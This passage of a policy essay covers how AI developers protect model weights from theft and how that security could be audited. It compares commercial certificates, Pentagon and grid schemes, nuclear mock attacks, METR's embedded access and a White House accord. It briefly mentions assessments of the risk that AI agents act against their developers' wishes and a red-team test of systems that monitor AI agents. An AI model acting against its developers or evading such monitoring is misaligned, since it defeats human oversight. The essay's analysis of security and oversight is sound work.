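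Thiergart and colleagues would use encrypted drives for any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the cap, even though this might rule out multi-site training. They offer only a "speculative" example of how such training could still work, in which sites doing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) exchange updates once a day. The drives would also need guarding, since each could hold a large part of a model.

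### What Anthropic has deployed and what it costs

Anthropic introduced egress limits in May 2025 as one of more than 100 new controls for Claude Opus 4. It called the limits "preliminary" and, unlike most of the other controls, experimental. Setting them had already brought an unexpected benefit, because the company had to work out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect intruders. Anthropic expected to lower the limits "over time" to the point where stealing weights without detection would be very difficult, which implies that they weren't low enough yet.

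Nobody outside Anthropic can say where its cap would fall in the table above. Anthropic says it removed some details from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of security and safety goals, to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. All full-time employees can read the complete version. Hiding the exact cap is reasonable, but customers and legislators then have to take the company's word for how much protection the cap provides.

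Other controls from May 2025 are more conventional. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access expires automatically. Company devices run only approved programs. Sensitive code changes need extra review and a cryptographic signature.

Requiring a second person's approval is important because it gives some protection against "sophisticated insiders," a group Anthropic doesn't promise to protect the weights from. Its standard defines them as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, so they are the employees who could most easily steal the weights.

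These measures seem to have taken fairly little staff time. Anthropic reported that its new rules for code changes did not significantly slow engineering, partly because Claude helped review routine changes. About 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related jobs, near the bottom of the 5–10% range it had expected to need.

Cutting the weights off from outside networks would be far more disruptive, but Anthropic said in 2025 that it might eventually have to do so. In an October 2026 update, it reported that it had built a prototype of its main workflows and infrastructure under "extreme security practices" and had explored which systems would take longest to adapt to air-gapped operation. Most of the effort went into trial environments that run workloads to test the effect on productivity.

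Experiments like this are more useful than more argument about whether SL5 would cripple a laboratory. They could show which restrictions would take a few minutes a day and which would stop research, and a regulator could then impose the least disruptive ones first. For egress limits, the regulator could start by requiring each developer to report, in confidence, how long it would take to transfer the smallest useful copy of a model out of its systems at the current cap.

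## How compliance is checked

If a regulator asks a developer how long a thief would need to copy out its model weights, someone has to check the answer. Industries check security in very different ways. A company that wants a commercial security certificate hires its own assessor and decides what the assessment covers, while an American nuclear plant has to fight off a mock attack in front of government inspectors.

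### Certificates that companies buy

Business customers most often ask for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and both Anthropic and OpenAI advertise that they have them.

An accounting firm writes a SOC 2 report on a company under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The company's managers write a description of the system. The report must cover security, and the managers can choose to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls are well designed on a single date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to 12 months. The company pays for the report and normally shows it only to customers who agree to keep it confidential.

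Managers can describe just the service that customers use, so the report could be clean and accurate without mentioning the training cluster or the checkpoints. Managers can also "carve out" suppliers such as a landlord or cloud provider, in which case the reader has to get a separate report on each.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for how a company finds its security risks, chooses controls and corrects mistakes. The company sets the scope of the certification, lists which of the standard's 93 controls it uses and explains why it leaves out the rest. An accredited firm audits the company every year and recertifies it every three years. The certificate is good evidence that the company manages risk sensibly, but it doesn't show which attackers the controls would stop.

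Under both schemes, a bad result has only minor consequences for the company. It may lose some sales, and it can hire a different audit firm next time. A regulator could still make good use of these audits by setting their scope itself, for example by requiring them to cover every system that holds a complete copy of the weights.

### FedRAMP and the Pentagon's certification scheme

Under FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for American agencies, the government chooses the controls from NIST's catalogue, with more than 300 for a moderate-impact system and more than 400 for a high-impact one. The cloud provider still hires and pays the assessor, but the assessor must be accredited, and a federal official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The assessor returns every year, and the provider reports on its known weaknesses every month. If its authorisation ends, the provider loses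 its government customers.

FedRAMP exists to protect federal data, so assessors look at the service that agencies use, not at a developer's other copies of the same weights.

The Pentagon created its scheme for contractors, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), in 2019 because contractors had been grading their own security, sometimes very inaccurately. The defence company MORSECORP, for example, reported a score of 104 in January 2021, on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant it hired put the true figure at −142 in July 2022, but the company didn't correct its score until June 2023, after the government had sent it a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million to settle the case.

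The government brought that case under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover up to three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly makes false claims. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* describes a steady series of these settlements in 2025. A false self-assessment can therefore be expensive for a contractor, but only if someone discovers that it is false.

CMMC's second phase would have required many contractors to get outside assessments from 10 November 2026, but the Department of War (the Pentagon) suspended it on 13 July. Contractors with sensitive government information still have to assess themselves against 110 requirements every three years and affirm each year that they comply. The government also does some assessments itself.

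Cost was one reason the Pentagon suspended phase 2 of its CMMC cybersecurity requirements. The Small Business Administration estimates that outside certification can cost a small firm about $593,800 (Regulatory Oversight, 2026). *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (SC Media, 2026) reports government research suggesting that many firms would leave defence work.

There were also too few assessors. Experts quoted in Host (2026), *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, wanted thousands instead of about 100 (presumably a count of firms). RADICL, a security vendor, counts 1,082 certified individuals in *What the CMMC Phase II Pause Means for Your Compliance Program* and notes that each assessment takes three, which makes about 360 teams. If each finished one assessment a week for 50 weeks, they would complete 18,000 a year. But RADICL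 estimates that at least 118,000 contractors will eventually need one, and a certificate lasts three years, so the teams would have to complete more than 39,000 a year to keep up.

Self-assessment hasn't become more convincing. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that contractors doubt their own scores even as those scores reach a record high. Two surveys by companies that sell to this market had a similar result, according to *Contractors’ CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026). By late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the CMMC programme, according to *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, 2026).

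This matters for weights because Congress told the Pentagon to base the AI security framework required by section 1513 on existing schemes, including CMMC. Freshfields expected the Pentagon to extend CMMC to AI. Neither reason for the suspension would apply to frontier developers, which are few and very rich. A bigger problem is that CMMC protects information that belongs to the government or that a contractor holds for it. A commercial model's weights are usually neither, so the Pentagon would have to add them explicitly.

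### Grid audits and fines

Power companies can't choose their auditors. NERC delegates audits to six regional bodies, which visit the companies with the most control over the grid about every three years and the others about every six, adjusting the schedule for risk. Between visits, companies certify their own compliance and report their own violations.

Companies find most violations themselves, partly because NERC reduces the penalty for those that report a problem and fix it. An auditor who comes every three years would miss most of these violations. The same arrangement would suit an AI developer that discovers an unregistered checkpoint. The developer should face a much smaller penalty for reporting the checkpoint than for hiding it.

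The maximum fine is more than $1.5 million per violation per day, but actual fines are much smaller than that would allow. Florida Power & Light paid the largest, $25 million, in 2009 over a 2008 blackout. The largest for security violations was $10 million in 2019, for 127 violations by a company NERC didn't name. E&E News identified the company as Duke Energy. If that's right, the fine was about 0.04% of its annual revenue.

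### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

At least once every three years, the NRC tests each nuclear plant's guards with a "force-on-force" exercise. A trained adversary team, using laser equipment instead of live weapons, tries to reach and simulate destroying a set of equipment whose loss could damage the reactor's fuel. The team's abilities are based on the design-basis threat. If the team succeeds, the plant must immediately add temporary protections, and the NRC can follow up with more inspections and penalties.

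These exercises have found problems that paperwork reviews missed. By early 1999, the NRC had tested 57 plants under an earlier version of the programme and found significant weaknesses at 27. The plants all had NRC-approved security plans and knew when the test was coming. The NRC cancelled the programme in 1998, then restored it after the decision became public.

Since 2005, federal law has required an unclassified report to Congress each year. The NRC has typically reported around 20 inspections a year, with the attackers winning a few exercises or none. The rules of the exercises and the expected attackers both changed after 2001, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with earlier ones, even though they look like a large improvement. Plants also still get advance notice, which lets them prepare.

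In 2004 the nuclear industry's trade association hired Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers, although Wackenhut also guarded about half of the plants they would attack. Congress's auditors pointed out the conflict of interest, and the 2005 law required the NRC to mitigate such conflicts.

Sites that hold nuclear weapons material have had worse problems. Guards at the Department of Energy's Y-12 site in Tennessee did very well in a 2003 exercise, but an inspector general found that some of them had seen computer simulations of the attacks beforehand. In July 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through Y-12's fences and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. Some cameras had been broken for months, and guards had got used to false alarms.

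A test for weights could work similarly. Testers would try to remove a harmless dummy file the size of the smallest useful copy of the model, and the regulator would record how far they got and who noticed. Unlike a mock gun battle, this test could run without warning on an ordinary working day.

### What outsiders have checked at AI companies

Outside assessors have published quite a lot about frontier models, but nearly all of it is about what the models might do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. METR (2026) also reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger from models that automate research, but neither review assessed whether a spy could steal the weights.

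The nearest thing to a public security test is a small exercise in which one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for security and for monitoring AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. That is roughly the effort of RAND's OC2 attacker class, one skilled person working for a few weeks, although this tester had the company's cooperation. It is encouraging that Anthropic allowed the test, but less encouraging that so little effort was enough to find new vulnerabilities. No outside assessor appears to have published a judgement on which class of attacker a particular developer could keep away from its weights.

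On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six people have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Staff can talk to them as they would to colleagues.

Anthropic doesn't pay METR for this. METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and relies on individuals, charities and public bodies for funding, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). This makes METR more independent than SOC 2 auditors, whose clients pay them. However, Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

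Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require cuts in narrow categories set in advance. These include customers' data, legally privileged material and model architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

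All four are known mainly for studying how models behave. Testing locks, firmware and management networks requires different skills, and neither company has announced an equivalent arrangement for it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites a similar point from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Embedded assessors are also insiders, so a developer should vet them and give them access to the weights only if their work requires it.

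### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checking:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and stop models from hacking systems
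- an internal team that checks the controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives everyone's reports and makes sure that problems are fixed

The structure is sensible and resembles how large companies check their accounts. But the controls cover what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended. An auditor could complete everything on Mascellino's list without examining how the company protects its weights. Amazon and Microsoft, whose data centres hold other companies' models, aren't among the signatories.

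The accord creates no legal duties. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Trump called it "morally binding" and talked of a committee of about ten people to oversee it. The accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law, which California has already considered. Its SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits, but SB 53 does not require them.

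The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December. They are to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The White House says they will also "aim" for a board committee to meet by then, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

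The accord also doesn't define an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it lacks rules on qualifications, independence and conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then be hired to approve them, or agree to a scope so narrow that a favourable report misleads people. Desai's firm sells these assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the Wackenhut episode suggests that the worry is reasonable.

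American accounting law partly addresses auditors' conflicts of interest. Since 2002, a listed company's independent audit committee has had to appoint the auditor, the auditor can't sell the company most kinds of consulting, and a public oversight board inspects auditors. The accord already provides for a board committee, so the companies could let that committee choose the auditor without waiting for a law.

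The different forms of checking compare as follows:

| Scheme | Who picks the assessor | What is tested | How often | Who sees the result | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Company | Controls in a system the company describes | Usually yearly | Customers, in confidence | Lost sales |
| ISO 27001 | Company | Risk management, within a scope the company sets | Yearly | Certificate is public, report is private | Lost certificate |
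| FedRAMP | Company, from an accredited list | Government's list of controls | Yearly, with monthly reports | Federal agencies | Lost government customers |
| CMMC since July 2026 | Mostly self-assessment | 15 or 110 requirements | 1 or 3 years | Pentagon | Lost contracts, damages for false claims |
| Grid audits | NERC's regional bodies | Binding standards | About 3 or 6 years | Regulators | Fines |
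| Nuclear mock attacks | NRC | Whether guards stop the attackers | 3 years | NRC; the public sees totals | Immediate fixes, possible penalties |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Ongoing | Public, with cuts | Bad publicity |
| White House accord | Company | Controls on models | Not fixed | Board committee | None in law |

### Whether a good audit means good security

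Companies that pass security audits still get hacked. The retailer Target passed its payment card audit in September 2013, and two months later thieves began stealing the details of about 40 million cards. Microsoft's cloud had SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP approval in 2023, when hackers used one of Microsoft's signing keys to read American officials' email.

These cases show that audits can fail, but not how often. Broader evidence is more favourable to basic controls. The British government says organisations using the five controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims, though some of that gap is probably because careful organisations are more likely to join. Verizon, which sold payment card assessments, used to report that it had never investigated a breach at a company that fully met the card standard at the time. But investigators look much harder after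 a breach than auditors do before one, and would find a lapse at almost any company.

The Pentagon doesn't seem to know which of its own rules work. When it suspended CMMC's second phase, it asked industry which of the 110 requirements "deliver meaningful risk reduction", according to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*. Contractors had been obliged to meet them since the end of 2017. Nearly all of this evidence also concerns criminals and ordinary hackers, so it is weak evidence about the states that worry people who want to protect weights.

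A stronger criticism is that compliance can displace security. Staff have limited time, and a manager who will be punished for a missing document may prioritise completing it over fixing a real weakness that no auditor asks about. In a 2014 study of American health care organisations, Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson found that proactive security spending was associated with fewer breaches and that outside pressure reduced the benefit.

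The power grid's early cyber standards let each company identify its own critical assets, and in 2009 NERC's security chief complained that only 31% of companies responding to a survey had identified any. Later versions set fixed criteria. For years the standards were also written for systems that each ran on their own physical machine, which made some companies wary of virtualisation, a common technique for running several systems on one machine. In 2026 regulators approved revised standards that are meant to fix this.

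Defenders of regulation can reply that both problems came from badly drafted rules, which regulators eventually corrected. Before the grid's rules became binding, a company could skip the work altogether. A better reply is to test security directly, as the nuclear industry does with mock attacks. A plant can't pass a mock attack by filing more documents, and the 27 plants with serious weaknesses already had plenty. The cheating at Y-12 shows that people can rig these tests too, but that takes deliberate effort, whereas a company can end up complying only on paper without anyone intending it.

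A regulator of model weights should therefore use documents mainly to check what paperwork can establish, such as who has access and where the copies are, and should test everything else.

### How often to check

An audit checks compliance at one moment, and NIST has warned that such checks are poorly suited to fast-changing systems. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wants CMMC to be more dynamic and less focused on single points in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

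The problem is worse for weights because they lose much of their value quickly. If a serious weakness appears at a random time and the next audit is certain to find it, the weakness stays open on average for half the interval between audits. That is 18 months with an audit every three years, six months with a yearly audit, and two weeks with a monthly one. Open models catch up within months, so an audit every three years would typically find the weakness after the model it exposed was out of date and its successors had been exposed too.

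Automated checks can run every day. Under a newer route called 20x, FedRAMP is moving towards evidence that a provider's computers produce and update automatically. Desai describes a joint scheme from the AICPA and the company AIUC that adds quarterly technical tests of AI agents to a SOC 2 examination. For weights, a computer could continuously compare the register of copies with what is in storage, and confirm that the cap on outgoing data is still in force. Automated checks can't show whether a guard would let a stranger in, so people still have to test that.

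Frequent tests are also too few to show that serious attacks would rarely succeed. If half of all serious attacks would succeed, a developer would still pass four quarterly tests in a row about 6% of the time, because $0.5^4 \approx 0.06$. To be 95% confident that fewer than one attack in 20 would succeed, the developer would need 59 passes in a row, since $0.95^{59} \approx 0.05$. At four tests a year, that would take almost 15 years, and the defences and the attackers would both change in that time. A regulator therefore learns far more from one failed test than from one pass, and if a developer never fails, its testers may not be good enough.

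### How much to publish

Audit reports raise the same conflict as developers' published security plans, between informing the public and helping thieves.

Grid regulators have become more secretive. NERC used to publish notices of security violations without naming the company, but reporters and campaigners sometimes identified it. In 2020 NERC and federal regulators stopped publishing the notices. Federal staff still release general lessons from audits, which help other companies, but customers can't find out whether their utility has been fined. The NRC also hides the details of mock attacks, but it does publish how many it ran and how many the attackers won.

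METR has a useful method for partly secret reports. In its assessment of the four developers, METR said that nothing cut from the report was important to the conclusions, except where noted. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to mark where it relied on evidence the public couldn't see, including five passages missing from Anthropic's public report. Readers can't check that evidence, but they know where they are relying on METR's word.

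A public summary of a weight security audit could include the audit's scope, the assessor's name and funding, the class of attacker simulated, and how many attacks were attempted and how many succeeded. These details would not reveal to a thief where the weaknesses are. The regulator would get the full report, with a deadline for fixing each weakness.

Deciding when to publish a failed test result is the hardest part, because the news could attract attackers before the developer fixes the problem. A regulator could withhold the result for a fixed period, such as six months, and then publish it whether or not the developer has finished the repairs. This deadline would pressure the developer to finish them, but it might also lead developers to choose more lenient testers, so the regulator should choose the testers.
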